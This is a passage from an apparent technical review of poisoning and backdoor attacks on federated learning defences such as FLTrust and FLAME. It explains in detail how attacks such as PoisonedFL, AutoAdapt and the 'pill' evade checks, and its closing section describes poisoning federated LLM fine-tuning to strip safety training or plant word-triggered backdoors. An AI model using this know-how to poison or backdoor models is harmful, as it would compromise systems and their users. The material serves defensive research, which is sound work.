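The attacker picks α and keeps it fixed. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attack with a fixed α is a poor test of a defence. Finding a good α takes many training runs, and the resulting model may still fail the check. If a defence measures two quantities on different scales, training may neglect the smaller one. A filter also accepts a range of values, whereas the penalty usually pulls the model towards a single value.

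Their method, AutoAdapt, treats evasion as constrained optimisation. The attacker first trains honest models on the clients it controls to find the normal range of each measure the server uses. These ranges become constraints, and AutoAdapt adjusts the weight of each constraint during training until the malicious model satisfies them all. The penalty for violating them then vanishes, and ordinary poisoned training resumes. Krauß and colleagues report that this makes testing a defence about 15 times faster than searching for α.

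The experiment used an image model trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. The table shows how much constrained training each malicious model needed before its distance from the global model fell within the range of the honest clients' models. An epoch, one pass through a client's data, was 40 batches.

| What had to look normal | Number of constraints | Constrained training needed |
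|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, whole model | 2 | 4 to 7 batches |
| Cosine distance, each of seven layers | 14 | 1 to 5 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean distance, whole model | 4 | 5 to 15 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean distance, each layer | 28 | 2 to 4 epochs |

In the last case, the models narrowly missed two of the 28 constraints. Backdoor accuracy in the malicious models was between 80% and 100% throughout these experiments and reached 100% in the global model after plain averaging.

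A good defence is supposed to force the attacker to choose between a stealthy model and a harmful one. Krauß and colleagues found that these measures did not force that choice, even when every layer had to pass two of them. They deliberately gave all clients IID data, because non-IID data widen the range of honest values and make evasion easier. Real deployments would therefore tend to be easier to attack than their test setup.

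These measurements concern the distance between a client's model and the global model. They don't involve FLAME's clustering, which compares clients with one another, or FLTrust's trust scores, which compare each update with one that the attacker cannot see. The approach needs a measure that the attacker can calculate and train against. Nine colluding clients can calculate distances among their own honest models, so the approach should carry over fairly directly to FLAME's filter. For FLTrust, they would have to rely on an estimate of the server update. Clipping and noise differ from these checks because they apply to every accepted update, so there is no range to stay inside.

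The result still weakens the evidence for both defences. Cao and colleagues' short random search and a constrain-and-scale attack with a hand-picked α are both easier to defend against than an attack that automatically searches for the edge of the accepted region.

### An attack on many boundaries at once

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) also starts from the idea that updates inside the accepted region can do harm. It sorts defences by how sharp the boundary of that region is, with some excluding updates outright and others only reducing their weight. Its untargeted attack, BAPerturb, picks a starting point near the boundary and then changes its direction slightly. The attack approximates the centre of the honest updates with the previous round's global update, so this step needs only what the server sends to every client.

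They tested it against 13 aggregation rules, including FLAME but not FLTrust. There were 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth of them taking part in each of 2,000 rounds. The attacker controlled fewer than half. The table gives the share of test images that the final model got wrong, under plain averaging and then under FLAME. (Zhao and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it has nothing to do with backdoors.)

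| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.15 |
| FedPerturb | 0.31 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| BAPerturb | 0.72 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.18 |

BAPerturb ruined the CIFAR-10 model under plain averaging and several robust rules, such as the trimmed mean, but with FLAME the model's error rate was only 0.18, compared with 0.14 under the least damaging attack tested. Of the 13 rules, FLAME had the lowest error rate under BAPerturb on all three datasets. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks perform poorly against some defences and leave improvements to future work.

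A mismatch between the attack and the defence may explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues class FLAME among the rules that smoothly reduce an update's weight, although they describe it in the same table as selecting a subset of updates, which is what its filter does. Their attack on rules with a sharp boundary also requires malicious updates to keep a minimum distance from the centre, and FLAME's clipping limits the effect of that distance. An attack built for FLAME's actual steps might do better, so 0.18 is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve in that set-up.

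Zhao and colleagues recommend boundaries that the server adjusts during training, because attackers exploit fixed ones. FLAME already recalculates its cluster and clipping bound every round, which is consistent with its good results here. But adjusting a boundary to the clients' updates also lets malicious clients influence where it lies.

FLAME's worst result in the comparison came from an older attack, FedPerturb, which changes only a small number of selected parameters. It raised FLAME's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.77, as high as under plain averaging. The error rate was only 0.13 under the coordinate-wise median, a much simpler rule. A large change to a few parameters out of millions may barely alter the angle between two updates, but a rule that examines each parameter separately can detect it.

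## Attacks spread over many rounds, many clients or few parameters

The attacks in the previous section are designed to do as much harm as possible in one round with updates that pass the server's check. FLTrust and FLAME check each round separately, and they reduce an update with thousands or millions of entries to its length and a few angles. An attacker can therefore spread the harm over many rounds, so that each update does little harm, or confine it to a few parameters that hardly affect the angles.

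### Small pushes that add up

Suppose the best value of some parameter is 0. In each round the honest clients move it 1% of the way back towards 0, and the malicious clients push it by 0.1. If the sign of the push is random in each round, most of the pushes cancel, and the parameter typically stays within about 0.7 of its best value. If the push is always positive, the parameter drifts towards 10, where the honest clients' correction equals the push. The pushes are equally large in both cases, so a check that examines each round separately cannot tell the two cases apart.

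FLAME's clipping limits the size of each malicious update but not the number of updates, and its noise mostly cancels over time because the server draws it afresh in every round. One malicious update among 100 can move the model by 0.01 × S in a round, where S is the clipping bound, so 1,000 rounds of updates in the same direction would move it by 10 × S if honest clients did not correct it. The noise in that direction would add up to only about 0.03 × S at λ = 0.001, or 0.3 × S at λ = 0.01.

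*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024; a different Xie from the one who proposed Zeno) found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect because malicious updates from different rounds partly cancelled out. Xie, Fang and Gong trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean and counted how many entries of a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, over 40% did so under the attack by Fang and colleagues, close to the 50% that random signs would give. That attack pushes against the direction in which the model would otherwise move, and this direction fluctuates once the model has nearly converged.

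### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for every parameter before it starts and keeps these signs throughout training. The direction has nothing to do with the data. A model that moves far enough in almost any random direction stops working. In each round, all malicious clients send the same update, which has the chosen signs, and the attacker sets its size in three steps:

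1. **Copy the shape of honest updates.** The attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts its own update scaled to the same length, and uses the absolute values of the remainder as an estimate of how much honest clients change each parameter.
2. **Set the length.** The update is c times as long as the last change in the global model, with c = 8 at the start.
3. **Check whether the attack is working.** The attacker counts how many parameters of the global model have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the count is no higher than chance would explain, the server is probably rejecting the updates, and the attacker multiplies c by 0.7. It never lets c fall below 0.5.

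The third step is very sensitive. In a model with 100,000 parameters, about 50,000 would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 158. At the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use, 50,368 matches, or 50.4%, are enough to show that the attack is getting through. The attacker needs only the global models for this test, which the server has to send to every client.

PoisonedFL also needs no training data and no knowledge of the defence, so the malicious clients can all be fake. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker could simulate phones on a laptop with Android emulators. In their tests, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 honest ones, so a sixth of all clients were fake. Training ran for thousands of rounds, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging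 of seven earlier attacks, five of which had access to every honest client's update.

| Dataset | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, best earlier attack | FLTrust, PoisonedFL | FLAME, no attack | FLAME, best earlier attack | FLAME, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 13 | 89 | 3 | 4 | 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17 | 21 | 88 | 16 | 19 | 72 |
| Purchase | 21 | 65 | 67 | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 47 | 89 | 38 | 43 | 80 |

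Random guessing has a 90% error rate on the three image datasets, so PoisonedFL made the FLTrust models nearly useless. The choice of direction hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, six different sets of random signs produced error rates of 88 to 90% under FLTrust and 81 to 87% under FLAME. On the same dataset, 60 fake clients among 1,200 honest ones were already enough to defeat FLTrust but not FLAME. Two of the three researchers, Fang and Gong, also designed FLTrust, so they probably implemented it correctly.

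In a system with a billion honest devices, the same proportion would mean 50 million fake ones, so the result matters more for open systems of modest size than for systems like Gboard. Xie and colleagues also accept that the attack is hard to carry out in cross-silo systems, where the clients are verified institutions.

### How PoisonedFL passed the two checks

On Purchase, FLTrust gave a fake client 0.8% of the total weight in a round on average, and an honest client 0.7%. About 24 fake clients took part in each round, so together they held about 19% of the weight, slightly more than under plain averaging. They should have received almost no weight, because their random direction should be almost at right angles to FLTrust's server update.

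Xie and colleagues do not explain why the scores were so high, but a possible clue is that the fake clients' weight varied five times as much between rounds as the honest clients' did. The fake clients all send the same update, so they presumably all scored zero in some rounds and far above the honest clients in others. Even when FLTrust rejects every fake client in a round, the effect of their earlier updates remains unless the honest clients' updates correct it.

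FLAME's filter let through 44% of the fake clients' updates on Purchase, the dataset where PoisonedFL did the least harm. The distance between the starting and final models shows how much of the attackers' influence survived the defense. Under FLAME, that distance was 22 to 26 units with earlier attacks and 66 with PoisonedFL. Under FLTrust, it was 27 to 45 units with earlier attacks and 391 with PoisonedFL.

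It is unclear whether the test used the complete FLAME. Xie and colleagues describe it as grouping clients by the cosine similarity of their complete local models and mention neither clipping nor noise, so Nguyen and colleagues' objection to other attack studies may apply here too. Comparing complete models also favours this attack, because a filter that does so is weaker against shortened updates. Clipping alone would not have been enough, since a defence that only clips and averages updates ended with error rates of 86 to 90% on the three image datasets.

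### Hiding the poison in a few parameters

An attacker can alter an honest update by multiplying one entry in every thousand by −10. If the chosen entries are of typical size, the altered update has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original and is 5% longer. Honest clients with non-IID data usually differ from each other by much more. The attack works if those few parameters matter more to the model than the rest.

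*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura et al., 2024) describes a hybrid attack that finds sensitive parameters with a pruning method, normally used to find the parts of a network that can be deleted. The attack makes larger changes to the sensitive parameters and small, steady changes elsewhere, which build up over rounds. The attackers do not need to know which defence the server runs. They control fewer than half of the clients, and far fewer in the experiments. The attack cut test accuracy by up to 55% with IID data, and sometimes made training diverge with non-IID data.

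Özfatura and colleagues list defences including Krum, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, but not FLTrust or FLAME. The listed defences all evaluate updates by Euclidean distance or parameter by parameter, so the results do not directly apply to methods based on angles.

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test of attacks on few parameters. Its method confines an existing attack to a tiny subnetwork, the "pill", which has one neuron or channel in each layer except the last two. The attacker starts from a random neuron in the first layer and in each following layer picks the neuron with the largest total weight on its connections to the one before. It poisons only these parameters and inserts them into an estimate of an honest update, made by averaging the updates its own clients would otherwise have sent. It shrinks the connections between the pill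 and the rest of the network towards zero, so that honest training elsewhere interferes less with the poison. Finally, it adjusts the size of the poisoned and honest parts to bring the whole update's angle and distance close to normal.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 30 clients, six of them malicious. The Min-Max attack keeps each malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

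| Attack | FLTrust, whole update | FLTrust, pill | FLAME, whole update | FLAME, pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – | 0.53 | – |
| Reversed updates | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trim | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Krum | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Min-Max | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The four original attacks did little against either method, but all of them did serious damage once they were confined to the pill. The poisoned updates pass FLTrust's check partly because most of their entries come from honest training. Guo and colleagues also found that training the malicious model for longer before poisoning it made the poisoned update less opposed to the server update.

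The models in this test got about half of the images wrong even without an attack. FLTrust did better on Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients and a much more accurate model. When 20% of clients were malicious, the pill version of the Trim attack raised its error rate from 0.12 to 0.52, and Min-Max raised it to 0.32, but the other two attacks raised it to 0.15 at most. When 10% were malicious, no attack raised it above 0.15.

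Checking each parameter separately also fails against some attacks. The coordinate-wise median withstood FedPerturb, the older sparse attack that defeated FLAME on CIFAR-10, but the pill raised its error rate from 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.78. DnC, which looks for outliers within random subsets of the parameters, had the smallest increase in error rate, from 0.46 to at most 0.58.

Backdoors can use the same idea. *FedBAP* (2025) describes the LP attack as finding the few layers that a backdoor mostly depends on and poisoning only those, with about the same effect as poisoning the whole model.

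### Triggers fitted to the current model

A backdoor also needs a smaller update if the model already gives the attacker's class a high probability on inputs with the trigger. In ordinary classifier training, the push that one example gives to the score of its labelled class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that class. If p is 1% on a trigger input, 1 − p is 0.99. If the attacker changes the trigger until p is 90%, 1 − p falls to 0.1, so the push is about a tenth as large. In the extreme case, the trigger already works on the unmodified model, so the attacker needs no malicious update and checks on updates cannot detect the attack.

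*SPA* (2025) explains why fixed triggers do badly on this measure. The features of an arbitrary sticker or pixel pattern conflict with the normal features of the target class, which makes the backdoored model look abnormal, and later honest updates gradually erase the backdoor.

One early attack of this kind came from *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023). It alternates between improving the trigger and flipping the signs of weights in the network's first layer to match it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, objected that such attacks fit the trigger only to the malicious client's own model, while the trigger has to work on the global model after everyone else's updates. Their attack therefore simulates resistance. The attacker makes a copy w′ of the global model w and trains it to answer correctly on trigger inputs, as if the server knew the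 trigger and were trying to remove the backdoor. It then adjusts the trigger to minimise

E(w) + β E(w′)

where E is the model's error on trigger inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen answer, and β is a weight. A trigger that still fools w′ should survive milder interference from honest clients.

Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL with 100 clients, ten drawn at random in each round, and report that it was up to ten times as effective as earlier attacks on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They left out FLTrust because it needs clean data at the server. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested A3FL against DeepSight, which, like FLAME, clusters clients with HDBSCAN and clips their updates. DeepSight failed to stop the attack, which reached a backdoor accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 92.5% under plain averaging.

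*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues) adapts the trigger's position instead of its pattern. For each poisoned image, the attacker finds the spot where the trigger makes the image look most like the target class to the model. Like the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), SADBA splits the trigger into pieces. DBA needs one malicious client for each piece, so four or nine, and its successor FCBA needs one for each combination of pieces. With nine pieces, FCBA needs 510 malicious clients, which is impossible in a system of 100. SADBA can spread the combinations over any number of clients, so one malicious client in 100 is enough. On Fashion-MNIST, with a trigger in four pieces, its backdoor accuracy was still 49% fifty rounds after the attack, compared with 31% for FCBA.

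That 1% is only the minimum for setting up the attack, and Feng and colleagues report no test against FLTrust or FLAME. SADBA still scales up the malicious updates to increase their effect, and FLTrust's rescaling and FLAME's clipping undo that scaling. The trigger placement might help against both methods, but it would have to be tested without the scaling. The most direct evidence against FLAME for this kind of attack is still the disputed result from *FTA*, which uses flexible triggers.

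### Decoy clients

Some malicious clients can serve only as decoys that help the others avoid detection, like those that send junk updates to disrupt K-means. *3DFed* combines such decoys with feedback between rounds. Its malicious clients plant a marker in their models and check whether it appears in the next global model to learn whether the server accepted their updates.

Obvious decoys have little effect on FLAME's filter, which rejects them as outliers, and each one leaves the attacker with one fewer client that might pass as honest. They have more effect on the clipping bound, because FLAME sets it to the median update length and still counts rejected clients. If 75 of 100 clients are honest, 20 malicious clients send enormously long updates as decoys, and the other five send backdoors at the clipping bound, the median lies about two thirds of the way up the honest lengths, at the 50th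 or 51st of the 75, instead of in the middle. With 49 malicious clients, it would lie near the top of the honest range.

Decoys have no effect on FLTrust, because a client that scores zero doesn't change the other clients' scores or the sum that the server divides by.

### Keeping a history of each client

Several defences use information that FLTrust and FLAME discard. FLDetector keeps a history of clients' updates and removes clients whose new updates are inconsistent with it. In Xie and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it completely stopped four of the seven earlier attacks. But PoisonedFL defeated it on all five datasets, with error rates of 90% or more. FLDetector classified every fake client as honest, because a client that pushes in the same direction for thousands of rounds stays consistent with its history.

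Acting on a wrong history can also do more harm than having no defence. Under Min-Sum, another of the earlier attacks, the MNIST error rate was 3% with plain averaging and nearly 100% with FLDetector, probably because FLDetector permanently removed honest clients and the server then retrained the model with too many fake ones.

Xie and colleagues also built two detectors against PoisonedFL. One flags clients whose update signs change unusually rarely between rounds. The other flags clients whose updates stay unusually close to those of other clients over 20 rounds, and the researchers helped it by telling the server the number of fake clients. Both caught the original attack. When the attacker flipped a random 8% of the signs in each update, or added different random noise to each fake client's update, both detectors failed and the attack still ruined the model. This is the best evidence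 on detection from clients' histories because the attacker knew exactly what the server measured.

The attack does leave one unavoidable trace, which is that the sum of a fake client's updates over many rounds will be unusually long, because most signs must stay the same for the updates to add up. But an honest client with rare data also sends updates in a steady direction, so its sum can be long too. An attacker who can easily create accounts can also use each one for a few rounds and then replace it, which leaves no history to examine.

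### Examining parts of a model, or combining tests

Checking each layer of an update separately makes it harder to hide a poisoned layer among many clean ones, so it should help against attacks like LP. It would probably help much less against the pill, which takes one neuron or channel from most layers and so is a small part of each. An attacker can also train against the layer checks, as the tests of AutoAdapt showed.

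Guo and colleagues gave the server full knowledge of how the pill works and had it check cosine similarity and distance together, but it still could not stop the attack. These conditions favoured the defence more than real ones would, since the server knew the attack and the attacker did not respond. Yue and colleagues choose between several defences by comparing their error on the server's data, which helps when an attack does visible damage within a round. A slow attack like PoisonedFL may change the error too little in any one round to affect the choice.

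A more promising approach examines a client model's internal representations of its inputs, not just its parameters. Even an optimised trigger produces inputs unlike real examples of the target class. Training on these inputs reduces the variation in the model's internal representations, and FeRA, the defence in *Defending the Edge*, looks for that reduction. It cut A3FL's backdoor accuracy from 92.5% to 1.3%, with main task accuracy at 84.3%. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under A3FL stayed below 2% even when the clients' data were strongly non-IID.

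A3FL appeared two years before FeRA, however, and was not designed to evade it. A fairer test would use an attacker who knows about FeRA and trains the malicious model to keep the variation in its representations normal, as AutoAdapt does with distances.

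## What the two methods require in real federated systems

FLTrust and FLAME both need access to every client's update. FLTrust compares each update with the server's own, and FLAME compares the clients' updates with one another. But people adopt federated learning to keep data private, and an update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it.

Perifanis and Pavlidis measured how much client updates reveal in their sketch-recognition model, where clients train only the last layer (12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network). Such updates leak less than updates to the whole network. Even so, from one client's update after a single training step on five drawings, a curious server could identify exactly which classes the client had drawn, though only with a well-chosen setting. The pictures it reconstructed looked like typical members of each class, not like the private drawings. When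 the server saw only the average of five or ten clients' updates, it estimated the number of examples in each class with 75% accuracy, worse than the 80% it would get by guessing equal numbers.

### Computing on hidden updates

Secure aggregation gives the server only the average of the clients' updates. One way uses two servers. A client whose value for some parameter is 5 might send 17 to the first server and −12 to the second, and a client whose value is 3 might send −4 and 7. The first server's total is 13 and the second's is −5. These add up to 8, the correct sum, although neither server has seen the 5 or the 3.

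The trick works for addition, but a robust rule needs more than that. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) states that almost all privacy mechanisms support only linear operations, while robust rules are often non-linear. FLTrust divides by lengths and replaces negative scores with zero. FLAME multiplies clients' updates together, finds a median and decides which clients belong to the cluster. The two servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation to carry out steps like these. FLAME's noise doesn't protect clients' privacy from the server, because the server adds it after reading every update.

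Nguyen and colleagues designed the encrypted version of FLAME for two servers that each hold part of every update. The servers must not collude, since they could recover the updates by adding their parts together. One round for their next-word prediction model, with 20 million parameters and 100 clients, took 22,082 seconds (about six hours), even with DBSCAN in place of HDBSCAN. The encrypted version was up to a thousand times slower than the unencrypted one.

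Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often unavailable, so the server has to wait for them anyway. That seems optimistic, since at about six hours a round, 100 rounds take almost 26 days and 1,000 rounds take more than eight months. Their two servers also shared a fast local network. Two organisations independent enough to be trusted not to collude would probably be further apart, so each exchange of messages would take longer.

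FLTrust should take less work to run privately than FLAME. If both servers know the server update, each can multiply its own part of a client's update by it without exchanging messages. In the example, if the server update's value is 2, the first server computes 34 and the second −24, and the total is 10, which is 5 × 2. The servers still have to multiply hidden numbers to find the length of each client's update, but they do so once per client, while FLAME with 100 clients multiplies hidden updates for 4,950 pairs.

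Setting negative scores to zero is harder. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, present ByITFL, a private FLTrust whose secrecy does not depend on limits to anyone's computing power. They approximate the zeroing step with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. No polynomial can be zero for all negative similarities unless it is zero everywhere, so some clients that FLTrust would exclude get a little weight. Take a simple quadratic fitted to the trust score, chosen here for illustration:

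0.094 + 0.5c + 0.469c²

The polynomial gives a fully reversed update (c = −1) a weight of 0.06. That is small compared with the 1.06 for a perfect match, but an honest client whose noisy update has a similarity of 0.1 gets only 0.15. A higher-degree polynomial would bring the reversed update's weight closer to zero but require more multiplications.

*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) cites several other private designs, including SafeFL, a 2023 framework that shares only its name with the detector by Dou and colleagues. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. In principle, these proofs suit a plain length limit especially well, because a client can prove that its update is short enough without anyone comparing it with other updates.

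### The server's workload

Without encryption, neither method requires much computation for a hundred clients. In the sketch-recognition test, FLTrust lengthened a 50-round run with ten clients by 6.4%, from 11.57 to 12.31 seconds. Both times include the clients' training, which the researchers simulated on the same machine.

| | Comparisons, 100 clients | Comparisons, 1,000 clients | Updates the server must hold at once |
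|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| FLAME | 4,950 | 499,500 | All |

For a model with 20 million parameters and 100 clients, FLAME's comparisons take about 99 billion multiplications, which a modern server can do in seconds. With 1,000 clients, they take about 10 trillion.

Memory may matter more than computation. A FLTrust server can compute its own update first, then score each client's update on arrival, add it to a running total and delete it. A FLAME server has to store every update, because it cannot choose which clients to keep until it has measured all the distances between updates. At four bytes per parameter, 1,000 updates to the 20-million-parameter model take up 80 gigabytes.

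### Who could collect a root dataset

Real federated systems differ greatly in who takes part. Cao and colleagues mention Google's Gboard keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

With millions of phones, the company that runs the app is the obvious party to collect a root dataset. It can ask its staff to produce examples, and it can also keep some of the data it used to train the model before federated learning began, which is how Perifanis and Pavlidis obtained theirs. But that data reflects what the model learned before release, and the company presumably turned to federated learning because phones hold different data.

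A group of institutions may have no neutral party to collect FLTrust's root dataset. If one hospital runs the server and uses its own records, FLTrust will judge the others against those records, and a hospital with different patients will score lower. Rival drug companies would probably be reluctant to share examples. Such groups could agree on public data, or each member could contribute a few records for the others to check. The second option is feasible only in a small group whose members know one another.

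FLAME avoids this negotiation but creates another. With ten hospitals it keeps at least six, and any that are excluded may ask why their data did not count. Its private version is more practical with so few clients, because ten clients make 45 pairs, compared with 4,950 for 100 clients, and two of the hospitals could run the two servers.

### How many clients an attacker can afford

For large phone systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that a provider needs anything as elaborate as either method, because of what an attack would cost. They estimate that a physical phone costs an attacker about $25, so 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, and the 25% that many papers assume would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to get past malware scanners and Android's device checks, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. A team capable of this could make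 money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more devices, but would probably control the server too, so no defence there would help.

In their experiments, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings when the server used an existing robust aggregation rule. A simple limit on the length of each client's update protected the model as well as rules that need much more computation. The limit also did not reduce accuracy when there were no attackers. With 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.6% with both the limit and plain averaging, compared with 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. Capping the number of examples each client could contribute was enough to protect against data poisoning.

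FLTrust and FLAME both limit the length of updates and ignore how much data a client claims to have. FLTrust adds trust scores to these measures, and FLAME adds clustering. If attackers in a large phone system are as rare as one in ten thousand, these additions probably don't provide enough extra protection to justify a root dataset, the loss of secure aggregation and the rejection of many honest clients.

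That estimate depends on the size of the system. At the same price, a thousand phones cost $25,000. They are a negligible share of Gboard's users but 5% of the users of an app with 20,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the provider can keep out fake accounts, and argue that a provider facing millions of them should fix that problem before using federated learning. PoisonedFL, which needs only simulated phones, ruined models protected by a length limit when a sixth of the clients were fake. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the provider can verify that each client is a real, separate device.

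Their experiments also did not test backdoor attacks, which can succeed without lowering the model's overall accuracy. In FLAME's comparison, clipping and noise without the filter left backdoor accuracy at about 14% on two of three datasets.

When the clients are institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective, even with plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. The sketch-recognition tests partly support the finding on data poisoning. With one malicious client out of ten, backdoor accuracy under plain averaging was 0.73%, compared with 0.42% with no attack, and label flipping had no effect. With three malicious clients, however, both attacks had some success.

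The effect of label flipping also depended on which clients the attacker controlled. Three clients who held 64% of the circle drawings made the model classify 12.6% of circles as donuts, while five clients who held 21% had no effect. A single hospital that treats most patients with a rare disease could therefore do more harm than several other hospitals combined, and its honest updates are also the hardest for other clients to check.

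### What providers have used

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice. FLTrust appeared at a conference that same year and FLAME a year later, so the remark doesn't show whether anyone has adopted them since. Researchers have built working versions of both for testing and teaching, rather than for services with real users. FLAIRS runs FLAME on a programmable chip, and Perifanis and Pavlidis published notebooks for a summer school in October 2026 that run FLTrust in a web browser.

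### Fine-tuning language models

Federated learning increasingly starts from a pretrained large language model, which the clients adapt with their own text. A complete update to a model with eight billion parameters takes 32 gigabytes, so a FLAME server with 100 clients would have to store more than three terabytes. Clients therefore usually train adapters. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original parameters stay fixed. For each large matrix it adapts, the client trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to the large one. With Llama-3.1-8B, this can reduce what each client sends to only 3.4 million parameters.

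Adapters make both defences much cheaper. If the running time of private FLAME grew in proportion to the number of parameters, six hours would shrink to about one. They do not make the defences more accurate, and the tests so far are discouraging for FLAME. (The Federated Laplace-Aligned Mixture of Experts of November 2026, which personalises adapters for each client, is also called FLAME but is unrelated.)

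Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested FLAME on adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the ten clients were malicious and trained on harmful questions and answers to make the model help with dangerous requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which the model's answer passed a pattern-matching safety check. The last column shows the best-performing version of the paper's own defence, a classifier that recognises malicious adapter updates.

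| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients' data | No attack | Averaging | FLAME | Safe-FedLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 90.8 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 91.9 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 84.8 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 90.6 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 92.5 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 82.3 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 79.6 |

FLAME did no better than averaging in the first row and worse in the other three. The set-up explains some of this, because the server drew only three of the ten clients in each round. At least two of the three were malicious in 22 of the 120 possible draws (18%). In a group of three, FLAME needs a cluster of only two, so it would tend to keep the two malicious clients and reject the honest one. But if it had worked in the other 82% of rounds, it should still have beaten averaging, so the filter probably often failed even against a single malicious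 client.

The comparison favours Safe-FedLLM because Tao and colleagues trained its classifier beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, generated from the same datasets. A real server would not know in advance what the attack would look like.

Under averaging, two malicious clients out of ten lowered the model's safety score in the first row's setting from 90.8 to 60.8, while its helpfulness score on ordinary questions did not fall. These attackers only poisoned their data, an attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues had found harmless when the clients were institutions. Undoing a model's safety training seems to be much easier than lowering its accuracy.

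FLAME did better on language models that clients trained from scratch. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 200 clients, drew 20 per round, and had the malicious ones replace every word the model should predict with a random one. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing. For a GPT-style model, raising the malicious share from 0% to 40% increased perplexity by 28% under averaging, 48% with a length limit and 15% under FLAME, the smallest increase among the six existing methods. The paper's own defence, which examines only the parameters that rescale signals between layers, held the increase to 3%. At 40%, the attacker has a majority in about one round in nine, so FLAME was unlikely to stop the attack completely. The GPT-style model had also learned little, with a perplexity of about 1,250 under the paper's own defence and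 no attack, so these results may not carry over to useful models.

Neither set of experiments included FLTrust. The closest evidence comes from the sketch-recognition test, which also trained a small part of a model that already worked. In that test, every client received a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. Scores averaged about 0.4 for honest clients and 0.2 for malicious ones, which cut the combined weight of three clients with a backdoor from 34% to 18%. With five such clients, backdoor accuracy rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50 and was still rising when training stopped, so FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. For a language model, the root dataset would probably also need examples of harmful requests that the model should refuse, because otherwise the server update would contain little information about the behaviour the attacker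 wants to change.

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) criticises federated systems for checking and averaging the adapter matrices A and B separately, although the model uses only their product. If an attacker makes both matrices 50% larger, each looks moderately unusual, but the change to the model is 2.25 times as large. A length limit or a cosine similarity computed on the entries of A and B does not measure that change directly. A server could multiply the matrices before checking them, but it would lose much of the saving that adapters bring.

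Some attackers can plant a backdoor without controlling any clients. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) consider poisoned examples that honest clients pick up from public or crowd-sourced data, which they say an attacker can plant for no more than $100. They trained adapters for two seven-billion-parameter models with ten clients. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, backdoor accuracy was between 93% and almost 100%, even when the trigger was an ordinary word such as "Firstly". With 2% poisoned, it was above 70%.

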